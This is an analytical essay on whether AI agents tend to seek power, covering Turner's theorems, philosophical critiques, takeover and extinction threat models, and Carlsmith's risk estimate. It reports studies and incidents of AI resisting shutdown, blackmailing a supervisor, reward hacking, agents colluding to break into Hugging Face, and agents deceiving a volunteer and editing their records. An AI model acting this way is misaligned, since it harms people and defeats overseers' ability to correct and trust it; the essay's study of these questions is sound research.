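Turner and colleagues start from any reward function and shuffle which state gets which number, so the rewards don't need to be random. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 5, 3 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them, and only six put the 10 on shutdown, so the agent should stay on in the other 18, or three-quarters again. When they write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of these shuffled versions.

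Their original proof guaranteed only that at least half of the versions favour staying on. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), raised this to at least three-quarters for a small example much like the one above. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, which has very many possible states, perhaps one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

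The theorem connects survival with power by defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent's power in a state *s* is:

power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (best total reward from *s* − reward at *s*)

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards relative to earlier ones. Subtracting the reward at *s* leaves out what the agent gets for the state it is already in, and the first factor keeps power finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that is shut down has a power of 1/2, because it is stuck with whatever reward that state has. An agent that can stay in either of two states has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random rewards.

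### What the theorem assumes

Turner and colleagues write that their results don't prove superintelligent AI will seek power. The proof covers agents that act optimally in a finite world and can see exactly which state they are in. Real AI systems do neither, but the researchers expect their main conclusions to generalise.

The result also depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cares mostly about its next step might accept shutdown if shutdown gave a slightly higher immediate reward than the first step towards A, B or C. For less patient agents, the researchers prove similar results only in environments with a stricter kind of symmetry, where one action offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, and possibly more.

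Counting every shuffled version equally is the most questionable assumption. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions, so designers' choices may be far from typical. But they say it may still be hard to find a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Shutdown isn't very special in the mathematics either. The same result implies that a patient robot will tend not to stay forever in one particular spot in the middle of a room, because it could end up in many other places. Nobody would call that seeking power. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave it, so the robot has to avoid it altogether, whereas it can pass through the middle of the room on its way elsewhere.

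Agents don't always seek power, even in the theorem's sense of the word. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one move leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3. The second move is still optimal for two-thirds of reward functions, because for those the more powerful position is a detour from what the agent wants. Similarly, a student who already knows she wants to be a nurse may do better to start nursing school than to take a general degree that keeps more careers open.

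The theorem also doesn't model people. The researchers conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", a claim that matters more to the short argument than anything they proved. But they add that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers others.

### From perfect agents to trained ones

In the 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli weakened the assumption of perfect behaviour by extending the theory to "retargetable" decision-makers, meaning any system that people could redirect towards different outcomes by changing some parameter, such as the reward. A thermostat is a simple example, because turning the dial changes the temperature it produces. If most settings of the parameter lead to outcomes that only a running system can reach, then most settings lead the system to avoid shutdown, even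 if it isn't very good at achieving its goal.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a further extension by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who considered agents that learn one of the many goals that fit their training. They argue that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is closer to Bensinger's worry, since he also expects trouble in situations that training didn't cover.

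Neither extension can establish what goals a training run produces, so both face the objection that Belrose and Pope raise against counting arguments. Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward, and *The Veto Variable* applies his warning to these theorems. An AI may learn habits that earned reward without having reward as a goal.

### What critics say about the theorem

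Thorstad accepts the mathematics but thinks it doesn't support the conclusion the argument needs. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which he thinks matters mostly at a later stage of the case for risk. If an AI is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown explains why people can't simply turn it off, but not why it would try to disempower them. The kind of power the theorem describes is also compatible with good goals, since an agent that wants to save the whales will seek a position that makes it better able to save them.

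Supporters can answer that the two stages are connected, because an AI that people can switch off has a reason to take that ability away from them. Thorstad accepts that this argument would work if the AI had to disempower humanity completely to stay on. But it might manage with something much less drastic, such as hidden backups. People could find the backups, though, so an AI that needed to be almost certain of surviving would have more reason to disempower its opponents than one that could tolerate some risk.

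His second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move around this network but never leave it. If the network has nine states and there are three end states outside it, the earlier reasoning implies that the agent should enter Dreamland for three-quarters of reward functions. Unless developers can make most AI safe by telling it about such harmless states, something is wrong with the counting.

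The natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see no important difference between the nine states. A system that wants to build bridges gets no bridges in any of them. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means abandoning the original method, which counted states regardless of what the agent cared about. Supporters can instead argue that the goals that worry them concern the world outside the machine, where a running machine can usually produce more distinct outcomes than one that is off or counting sheep. This is a reasonable assumption about goals, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

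Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an agent by shuffling its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, he would rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more shuffled versions in which he commits a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

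This objection is strong against anyone who treats the theorem as a forecast, but it assumes that training shapes an AI's values at least roughly as well as an upbringing shapes a person's. If so, shuffled values are irrelevant, but if training leaves large parts of a goal undetermined, those parts may be close to shuffled. The theorem doesn't show which is true, so it adds little to the case for catastrophe unless developers are already failing to instil the right goals.

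All three objections are to the strongest claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad barely disputes that power is useful, and is willing to suppose that AI would sometimes pursue it, as people do.

### Other objections from philosophers

J. Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental Divergence* goes further and questions how many subgoals are convergent. According to Bales and colleagues, he concludes that some of the proposed subgoals are plausibly convergent and others are not. Thorstad reports that Gallow, like Turner, finds a tendency to keep options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close options, since it would leave an AI with fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes preserving options from maximizing the chance that they remain. For example, a traveller may prefer a ticket she can change without doing everything she can to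 prevent trains from being cancelled.

Gallow's results therefore challenge both the claim that many of these subgoals are useful and the step to catastrophe. But Bales and colleagues point out that he assumes an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires. If a similar assumption makes Turner's theorem a poor guide to real systems, Gallow's assumption also limits how reassuring his results are.

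Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is convergent, but thinks it may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do. We often can't rank two options by power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, an AI might have to choose between controlling a shipping company and controlling a biology laboratory. The company would give it more power to move goods and the laboratory more power to make drugs, but neither would give it more power overall. This objection applies to the middle claim, that agents will pursue power, because two agents that both find power useful may make opposite choices.

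Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An AI that controlled everything would have both the company and the laboratory, so there would be no need to rank them. This exception helps Bensinger, because his argument is about AI that already has a decisive advantage, and Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most predictive in that case. Before an AI has such an advantage, its behaviour depends much more on its particular goals.

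Thorstad also addresses an informal argument that goes straight from misaligned AI to human disempowerment. He objects that almost any AI would be misaligned to some degree. For example, an AI would be misaligned if it valued people drinking green tea slightly too highly. The danger requires much worse misalignment, and he describes two possibilities. The AI might care far too little about human disempowerment, or it might value achieving another goal enough to outweigh any concern it has for people.

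Thorstad also tested the old worry that AI will follow instructions literally. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is given the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this if it were superintelligent and had only that goal. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its response is decent evidence that AI needn't misunderstand what people mean but, like GPT-4's good behaviour, poor evidence about what a much stronger system would do.

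*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), an experimental study of how such tendencies change during training, argues that these critiques don't remove the safety concern but do change what evidence its supporters have to supply. The claim that power is useful holds up fairly well. To get from that claim to a takeover, supporters have to argue that an AI would have a particular kind of goal, one that reaches far into the future, always benefits from more resources, and faces little competition from concern for people.

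### How losing resources could kill people

An AI taking control of the world would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. MIRI describes three ways it could also lead to extinction: the AI could kill people to use the matter they are made of, to remove potential rivals, or as a side effect of its industry.

The point about matter is the weakest if taken literally. Eight billion people averaging 60 kilograms weigh about half a billion tonnes, or roughly one part in 12 trillion of the Earth's mass, so an AI would gain almost nothing by using human bodies as raw material. It would gain much more from the land, water and sunlight that people live on, so this route is better understood as displacing people. An AI that cared only about its own goal would have no reason to leave people even a small share of these resources, but because it would gain little by taking that share,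 a small drawback or scruple would be enough to stop it.

Humans are a bigger concern as rivals, because they could build a second AI with different goals. MIRI expects that an AI would permanently eliminate all its rivals if it could do so easily. But the more completely an AI dominates people, the less of a threat they are. It could confiscate their computers and chip factories and watch them closely. Rivalry is therefore a strong reason to disempower humanity but a weaker reason to kill everyone, unless killing people takes fewer resources than guarding them.

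On the third route, people die as a side effect. MIRI thinks that waste and heat from rapidly expanding industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

The speed of expansion matters a great deal. The Earth absorbs roughly 6,000 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity now uses. If an AI's industry started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every month, it would heat the Earth as much as the Sun does after about 13 months. If it doubled every year, that would take about 13 years. Such heating would require an energy source like nuclear fusion, because sunlight that reaches the ground warms the planet whether or not anyone uses it. Whether industry could double that fast is part of the dispute over decisive advantage. But even the slower growth ends in extinction if nobody can stop it and the AI doesn't care to.

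### Whether AI would rather trade

Some optimists think AI would keep people around because it could profit from trading with them. They appeal to the principle of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. Even somebody who is better at everything can gain by trading with somebody who is worse.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 circuits or inspect 100 pipes, while a person can design one circuit or inspect ten pipes. If the AI inspects ten pipes, it gives up designing ten circuits, whereas the person would give up only one. The AI could pay the person the equivalent of five circuits to inspect them, and both would be better off.

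MIRI replies that this fails when one side would gain more by overpowering the other than by trading. Ricardo's principle compares trading with not trading and doesn't cover taking resources by force. In the example, trade earns the AI the equivalent of five circuits an hour. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run machines that design 20 circuits an hour, the AI would gain more by taking the land and energy.

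MIRI uses horses as an illustration. Once people had cars, they replaced their horses and turned the surplus into glue, rather than continuing to trade with horses for whatever they still did comparatively well. After that, horses' survival depended on how fond people were of them.

The horse example shows that being useful is no lasting protection, but humans have protections that horses lacked. Horses never traded with people, who owned them, decided how many to breed and could sell them for slaughter. Humans own property, make laws and can refuse to hand over control. Those protections matter only while humans can enforce them, so they delay a similar outcome without ruling it out. In one respect humans would be worse off than horses, because they could build a rival AI, which would give an AI a reason to act against them that farmers never had with horses.

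Cars and tractors now do nearly all of horses' old work, but millions of horses are still alive because people enjoy riding and looking at them. A critic can use the same example to argue that even casual affection for another species may be enough to save it.

Trade protects people best when neither side can easily overpower the other. Bensinger cites an earlier MIRI paper for the point that agents of similar ability have reason to compromise, while an agent with a strong advantage may take what it wants. Comparative advantage is therefore a reasonable source of hope when many powers are balanced, but it offers little to people whom an AI has already overpowered.

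### Modest goals

Many goals don't require taking the whole planet's resources. Grace points out that a person who mainly wants to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to play better chess. An AI has a reason to transform the world only if it cares enough about the distant future. She notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years ahead, so customers may not pay for AI with very long-term goals. Training for short tasks might still produce long-term goals by accident, and she doesn't claim to know how often.

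A goal can also be easy to satisfy. An AI that wants one good bridge may have no use for a second. The usual reply is that it could always make more certain of its bridge, and for that it would want more power. This reply is correct as far as it goes, but a calculation shows how much it requires. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of getting its bridge by ordinary work and would have a 99.9% chance if it controlled the world. If a failed takeover would mean no bridge, trying is worthwhile only when:

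chance that the takeover succeeds > 0.99 / 0.999, or about 99.1%

An AI with an ambitious goal might have a 1% chance of achieving it by ordinary means and a 90% chance with total control. It should attempt a takeover if the chance of success is above 0.01 / 0.9, about 1.1%. This AI might gamble early, while the AI with a modest goal would wait until success was almost certain. Bensinger's condition that killing everyone must be "cheap and reliable" is therefore much harder to meet for some goals than for others.

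Developers might try to make an AI modest by limiting how hard it tries. Bensinger doubts that this would last. The limit makes the system less effective, so there is pressure to remove it, and an AI that doesn't try very hard may still build a successor that does. He thinks developers would have to make the AI actively want to keep the limit, which he considers an unusually difficult case of giving it the right values.

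His point about successors is good. It doesn't show that every modest system will build a ruthless one, since that takes effort and creates a potential rival. But in a world with many AI systems, nearly all of them would have to stay modest, or the modest ones would have to help restrain the rest.

### Whether a little concern would save people

An AI could have mostly wrong goals and still care slightly about humans. This is more likely for a system that learned from human writing than for one with random goals. How much this would protect humans depends on what the AI would have to give up for them.

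In the bridge example, a takeover improves the AI's chances by at most 0.9 percentage points. If the AI counted human disempowerment as a loss of even 1% of the value of achieving its goal, it would leave people in charge, even if it were certain to win. The ambitious AI could gain up to 89 percentage points, so its concern for human freedom would have to be nearly as strong as its main goal to prevent a takeover. An AI whose main goal far outweighs its other goals has Thorstad's second kind of dangerous misalignment.

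Once an AI has taken control, it may give up much less by letting people live than it would have by leaving them in charge. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could build throughout the solar system would lose very little in the long run by leaving the planet habitable, so a very weak preference for keeping humans alive might be enough for it to do so.

Protecting the air and water would set the AI back much more at the start, when nearly all of its factories, mines and power stations would be on Earth. If its industry doubled every year, a year's delay would leave it with half as much industry at any given date until growth slowed. An impatient AI might not accept that, even though it would lose very little in the long run.

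An AI's slight concern for people could also take a form they would hate. An AI that had learned to like human approval might keep a small population of people bred to approve of everything. Humanity would survive, but it would lose its future as completely as if it had gone extinct.

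## Comparing the prediction with how current systems behave

The short argument's fourth claim is about AI that could take control of all resources, which no AI can do yet. But the reasoning behind the claim also applies to weaker systems. It predicts that an agent will seek access, information or continued operation when these help with its task. It also predicts that agents will do little open-ended gathering of resources as long as their goals end with their tasks, and that they won't attempt a takeover, because an attempt would fail.

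The predictions about resources and takeovers hardly test the argument, because its supporters and people who think AI will never seek power both expect no takeover attempt this year. If a supporter gave a 99% chance of no attempt and a sceptic gave 100%, a year without one would lower the odds on the supporter's view by only 1%. Such a year would be even less informative if MIRI is right that a dangerous AI would hide its aims until it could win.

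The argument depends on agents breaking rules more often when that is the only way to succeed. This prediction about useful access could have failed if agents had kept to their instructions however hard the task became, or if they had broken rules at random or whenever a scenario sounded dramatic, whether or not it helped them. If a supporter gave the predicted pattern a 95% chance and a sceptic gave it 60%, finding it would multiply the odds on the supporter's view by about 1.6. The gain is modest because many sceptics also expect AI to take useful shortcuts.

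### Models that carried on after a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, drew attention in 2025 with a test of whether models allow people to shut them down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a later version of the study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. Thirteen models were given a list of maths problems, and partway through they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

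When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they added that it should comply even if this interrupted its work, but only 2% of the time when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were responding to ambiguity about which instruction to follow, because the user had also asked them to finish the problems. Their *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar test of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

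| Instructions to the model | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Solve the problems, but allow a shutdown if a notice comes | 84% |
| Put shutdown ahead of everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

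Google DeepMind used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a run as a failure if the model did anything except comply immediately, even if it only tried to save its answers first. Gemini's 7% compliance rate therefore doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of shutdowns. The clearer instructions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 runs with those instructions, so its true failure rate in that test is probably below 0.3%. That rate is less reassuring for a system that people might use millions of times a day than for a maths quiz.

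If the model had a general drive to survive, the drive should still have been present after the model submitted its answers, but the researchers saw no sign of one. The short argument doesn't depend on such a drive. A model that has finished its only task no longer has an instrumental reason to stay on.

One commenter on the post argued that the models had followed this reasoning but gave more weight to explicit instructions. The commenter said developers can forbid harmful shortcuts one at a time but can't list them all. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about a single task differs from a general tendency, learned in training, to stay on whenever possible. The researcher thought that reasoning about the task and following instructions were enough to explain the results. The commenter saw no need for a separate tendency, because a model that thought harder would notice that staying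 on helps with many more tasks.

If the commenter is right, greater ability could be enough to make this behaviour dangerous, but if the researcher is right, training would also have to produce a goal that lasts beyond the task. The experiment can't show which of them is right, because the models had only one task.

Ambiguity also doesn't excuse everything the models did, since Gemini sometimes tried to disable the shutdown even after being warned to allow it. But in 89% of the runs where it failed to comply after the warning, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. A model that treats the notice as part of a puzzle may behave differently when the shutdown is real.

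Thorstad grants that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations unless developers intervene, but he doubts that this makes them likely to resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. The maths test involved no serious harm, and it was one study of one task. He adds that the problem lay largely with Grok 4. That is true of resistance to explicit instructions, but without those instructions all three of the most capable models usually resisted.

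### Blackmail in a fictional company

In "Agentic Misalignment" (2025), Anthropic tested what models would do inside fictional companies. In the case Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

This is more worrying than the maths test because the model was willing to harm somebody to stay on. But the emails read like the start of a thriller, with a threat, a secret and a deadline. A model trained on a vast amount of fiction might use the secret because characters in stories usually do. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) notes that in these experiments, changing how much the models suspected a test also changed their behaviour.

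Researchers at the University of California found that AI models would also act to protect other models. They suggested to Fortune (2026) that the models might be copying the way people protect loved ones and even strangers, or might have a general reluctance to harm other agents. Either explanation could apply to a model that gained nothing by helping another, whereas an instrumental explanation would apply only if the other model's survival served one of the helping model's goals.

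If a model sent a blackmail email because it was imitating a story, the email would still be harmful. But the model's behaviour would depend on how closely a situation resembled a story, so the theory of instrumental subgoals would be a poor guide to when the model was dangerous.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a test for self-preservation bias. Researchers show a model performance figures for an AI system in use and for a better candidate to replace it. They tell the model in one trial that it is the existing system and in another that it is the candidate, with the same figures both times. If its recommendation changes with its assigned role, the figures alone can't explain its choice. But the model might still be acting out a role, so the test can't fully separate self-preservation from imitation.

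### Tests based on ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid dramatic scenarios. They gave ten models seven computer tasks, such as saving the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ended it. In that task, the agent could save its work and request more time through the official procedure, or disable the cost controls as a shortcut.

Each task had eight versions, which varied whether anyone was watching, how clear the rules were, how much was at stake, whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it helped, and whether the official procedure worked. Three runs of each version gave 168 runs per model and 1,680 in total.

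The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about 57 of these, taking it in 17% of their runs, while the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. The rules permitted the shortcut in two of the eight versions, so the overall rate doesn't exactly measure disobedience.

Models' use of the forbidden shortcut increased most when the official procedure could no longer complete the task. It was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the ordinary version, or about 33 more cases with 210 runs of each version. Telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

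This is close to the pattern the short argument relies on. Imitation explains it less well, because a model imitating stories would probably respond more to high stakes than to a blocked form. However, even when the official procedure was blocked, the models failed the task in most runs rather than take the shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that taking a shortcut doesn't necessarily involve strategic planning against human interests.

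Instructions can also encourage such behaviour. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) sets out a test in which researchers add one of two short texts to the same request. One encourages the model to keep the resources it needs and avoid interruption, while the other tells it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The measure is:

steering gap = rate with the encouraging text − rate with the discouraging text

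A large gap would mean that a developer could suppress the behaviour with a sentence or two, but also that a careless or malicious user could bring it out just as easily.

### Whether more training makes it worse

If reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue goals, longer training might produce more instrumental behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released versions saved throughout its training. The researchers gave 16 of these versions the same 76 tasks, on topics such as evading shutdown, copying themselves and deceiving people. Another AI judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning.

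The rate was 25.0% after the model learned from example answers and 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. It reached 46.1% early in the final stage, where the model earned rewards for answers that a computer could check, then fell to 11.8% by the end. In an early check of a larger model from the same family, the rate was also lower at the end (22.4%) than after the example answers (35.5%).

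This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning makes a model more power-seeking. But OLMo was rewarded for solving problems with checkable answers, so rewards for long tasks in the outside world could still have that effect. The tasks also measured what the model wrote rather than what it would do with real access. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at the peak, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single percentage.

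The limit on answer length could also have affected the results. The researchers capped responses at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words, and later training might have changed how much of its reasoning the model could fit. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show whether the cap caused the fall at the end.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Two METR staff members, including Cotra, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

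OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents problems from ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The test's creators estimate that, contrary to their intent, 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Roughly 700 later took part in the attack.

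METR used AI to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in learning about or getting access to the program that would score their work. This was the main motive for about 60%, while roughly 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The attack was unnecessary because the agents had already worked out answers that would have earned full marks, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them.

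Two-thirds of the 100 agents were also interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials, which could help with many problems. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, since agents with different tasks became interested in the same resources. But their final goals were very similar, because they all had to pass the same kind of test. About 95% of the agents involved were also copies of a single experimental OpenAI model known for its persistence.

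Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to join the attack, and another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security). METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans, and none that alerted them.

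The agents did not consistently try to protect themselves. Some volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs but might help the others cheat. Bensinger's account of why AIs would preserve themselves allows for this, since the other agents could carry on with the same goal. Some also believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing forbidden answers. One wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was "rational."

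Another agent dropped a plan to interfere with the scorer because it thought the plan would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a 20% risk of spoiling its own result. It might have gone ahead if the odds had been better.

METR's conclusions about motives warrant some caution. The investigators couldn't read all the transcripts, many of which were enormous, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify them. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule this out. METR did find that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, which might have made their behaviour seem more reasonable than it was.

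### The British test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience later in July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs of a hacking exercise, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without permission, 19 times in total by AISI's count.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%). The samples are small, but the difference suggests that general ability isn't the only thing that matters.

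In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities to pressure the volunteer who reviewed changes, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the attempt. AISI was one of two testing organisations that reported new cases on August 4. Some of the attempts they reported did compromise outside systems, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

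AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence on a difficult task. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told it not to deceive people or misuse internet access. But some agents acted this way even when they had everything they needed to complete the exercise properly.

AISI doesn't know when the agents understood they were dealing with real people. An agent that thought everyone it contacted was part of the exercise would have shown poor judgment, but not necessarily a willingness to deceive real people. The internet access was deliberate and no agent broke out of AISI's isolated test environment, so the case is better evidence about what agents do with access than about whether they can escape.

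### Which explanation fits best

Reward hacking and instrumental reasoning are compatible explanations. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents' goal was to get a passing score without solving the problem as intended, which is reward hacking. Breaking into another company was an instrumental subgoal, a means of getting that score. A model can cheat because training taught it to pursue scores, and it can also reason carefully about how to get them.

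Badly configured tests explain part of what happened. Impossible problems gave agents a reason to look for other ways to pass, just as an unreachable sales target gives employees a reason to invent customers. But most employees wouldn't rob another company to meet the target. Requests from other agents may also have contributed. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have treated those requests as instructions.

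Imitation explains the blackmail and some of the loyalty between models better than it explains days of technical work directed at a scorer, or abandoning a plan because the odds were poor. The Hugging Face agents, for example, wrote about the "collective" and "permadeath", which sounds like science fiction. In the office tests, however, the effect was largest when the shortcut became necessary, a change that did not make the scenario a better story.

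The best explanation is that current agents reason instrumentally about their tasks, and that their instructions and training determine how far they go. A reader comment on an essay that one of the Hugging Face investigators first published on Planned Obsolescence similarly suggests that the system may simply be trying very hard to finish its task, using communication and concealment as means. The investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot". Both descriptions can be right, because trying very hard to finish a task was enough to cause a serious attack.

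Researchers could separate these explanations further by giving the same models solvable and impossible versions of one task, and separately varying how dramatic the scenario is. If the behaviour were more common in dramatic scenarios, imitation would be more likely. If it disappeared whenever the task was solvable, bad test design would explain more of it. If it were more common when it was useful, even with clear rules and a good chance of honest success, the case for instrumental reasoning would be stronger.

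### From one task to lasting control

In the July incidents, the Hugging Face agents mainly sought information and access that might help them pass the tests. The incidents do not show agents seeking control for its own sake or for a purpose that lasted beyond the tests. An agent that steals a password to finish a task is dangerous, but the short argument depends on an AI that would still want the password after the task was over.

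The attack does narrow the gap in one way, because hundreds of agents went into another company's systems just to pass a test. They thought they would probably fail by ordinary means and had little to lose by attacking, so even a small chance that it would help made it worthwhile. Limiting an AI to modest goals therefore doesn't guarantee that it will avoid drastic action.

There is less evidence about how long the agents would have wanted to keep the access. Some passed their notes to others as their runs ended, so the work could outlast a single agent, though it still served the same test. Many of the most active agents stopped suddenly on July 12, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. Nobody saw whether they would have given up their access after passing.

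Researchers could test this directly by letting an agent obtain a powerful login for one job, then giving it an unrelated second job and checking whether it kept the login. It would be more worrying if the agent hid the login, or accepted a lower score on the second job to keep it. One task used by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is a small step towards such an experiment. It tests whether an agent handling customer requests leaves hidden notes for future sessions when there is an approved way to hand over its work.

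If agents reliably gave up access they no longer needed, that would be evidence against the more dangerous kind of goal. The evidence would be stronger if the agents had no reason to suspect a test and if the behavior continued as models became more capable. MIRI's objection to tests that offer no real chance of a takeover would still apply. If an agent kept a login it no longer needed, that would be the first clear sign of a goal that lasted beyond the task, though it wouldn't prove that the agent would try to take over the world.

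Records of real incidents could also help. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to determine whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular reinforcement learning runs taught them to misbehave. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the Hugging Face investigation.

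## Combining the steps into a probability

Two people can accept the same list of steps and still reach totals of 5% and 77%, as Joe Carlsmith and Nate Soares did. A total depends on how likely each step is once the earlier ones are true, because those are the probabilities to multiply:

chance of A, B and C together = chance of A × chance of B if A is true × chance of C if A and B are true

Conditioning each step's probability on the earlier steps can make a big difference. Suppose a traveller's first train is late on 20% of days, and she misses her connection on 20% of days. Multiplying those figures gives a 4% chance of both happening on a given day. But if she misses the connection nine times out of ten when the first train is late, the chance is 18%. The steps towards an AI catastrophe may also be linked, as Bensinger's three strong defaults probably are.

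### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021) did the calculation in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking or political strategy. He chose 2070 as his deadline because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

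| Premise, assuming that all those above it are true | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
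| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith calls his total of about 5% highly unstable. Low but defensible figures for each premise gave about 1%, and high ones gave about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also regards the total as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises are false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

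In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10%. A change of mind about one premise could account for this, because doubling the probability of any premise doubles the total. Raising the fifth from 40% to 80% would have been enough. He had already considered raising it, because if AI does a trillion dollars of damage, it may well be able to do much worse.

Customers clearly want AI agents that can work unsupervised for days. A reader who now treats Carlsmith's first two premises as certain and keeps his other figures gets a total probability of about 10%. Nearly all the remaining doubt then comes from the third, fourth and fifth premises.

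### Why Soares got 77%

Carlsmith's appendix has a shorter version with three premises: that people can build such systems by 2070, that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe. He gives these 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares gives them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%.

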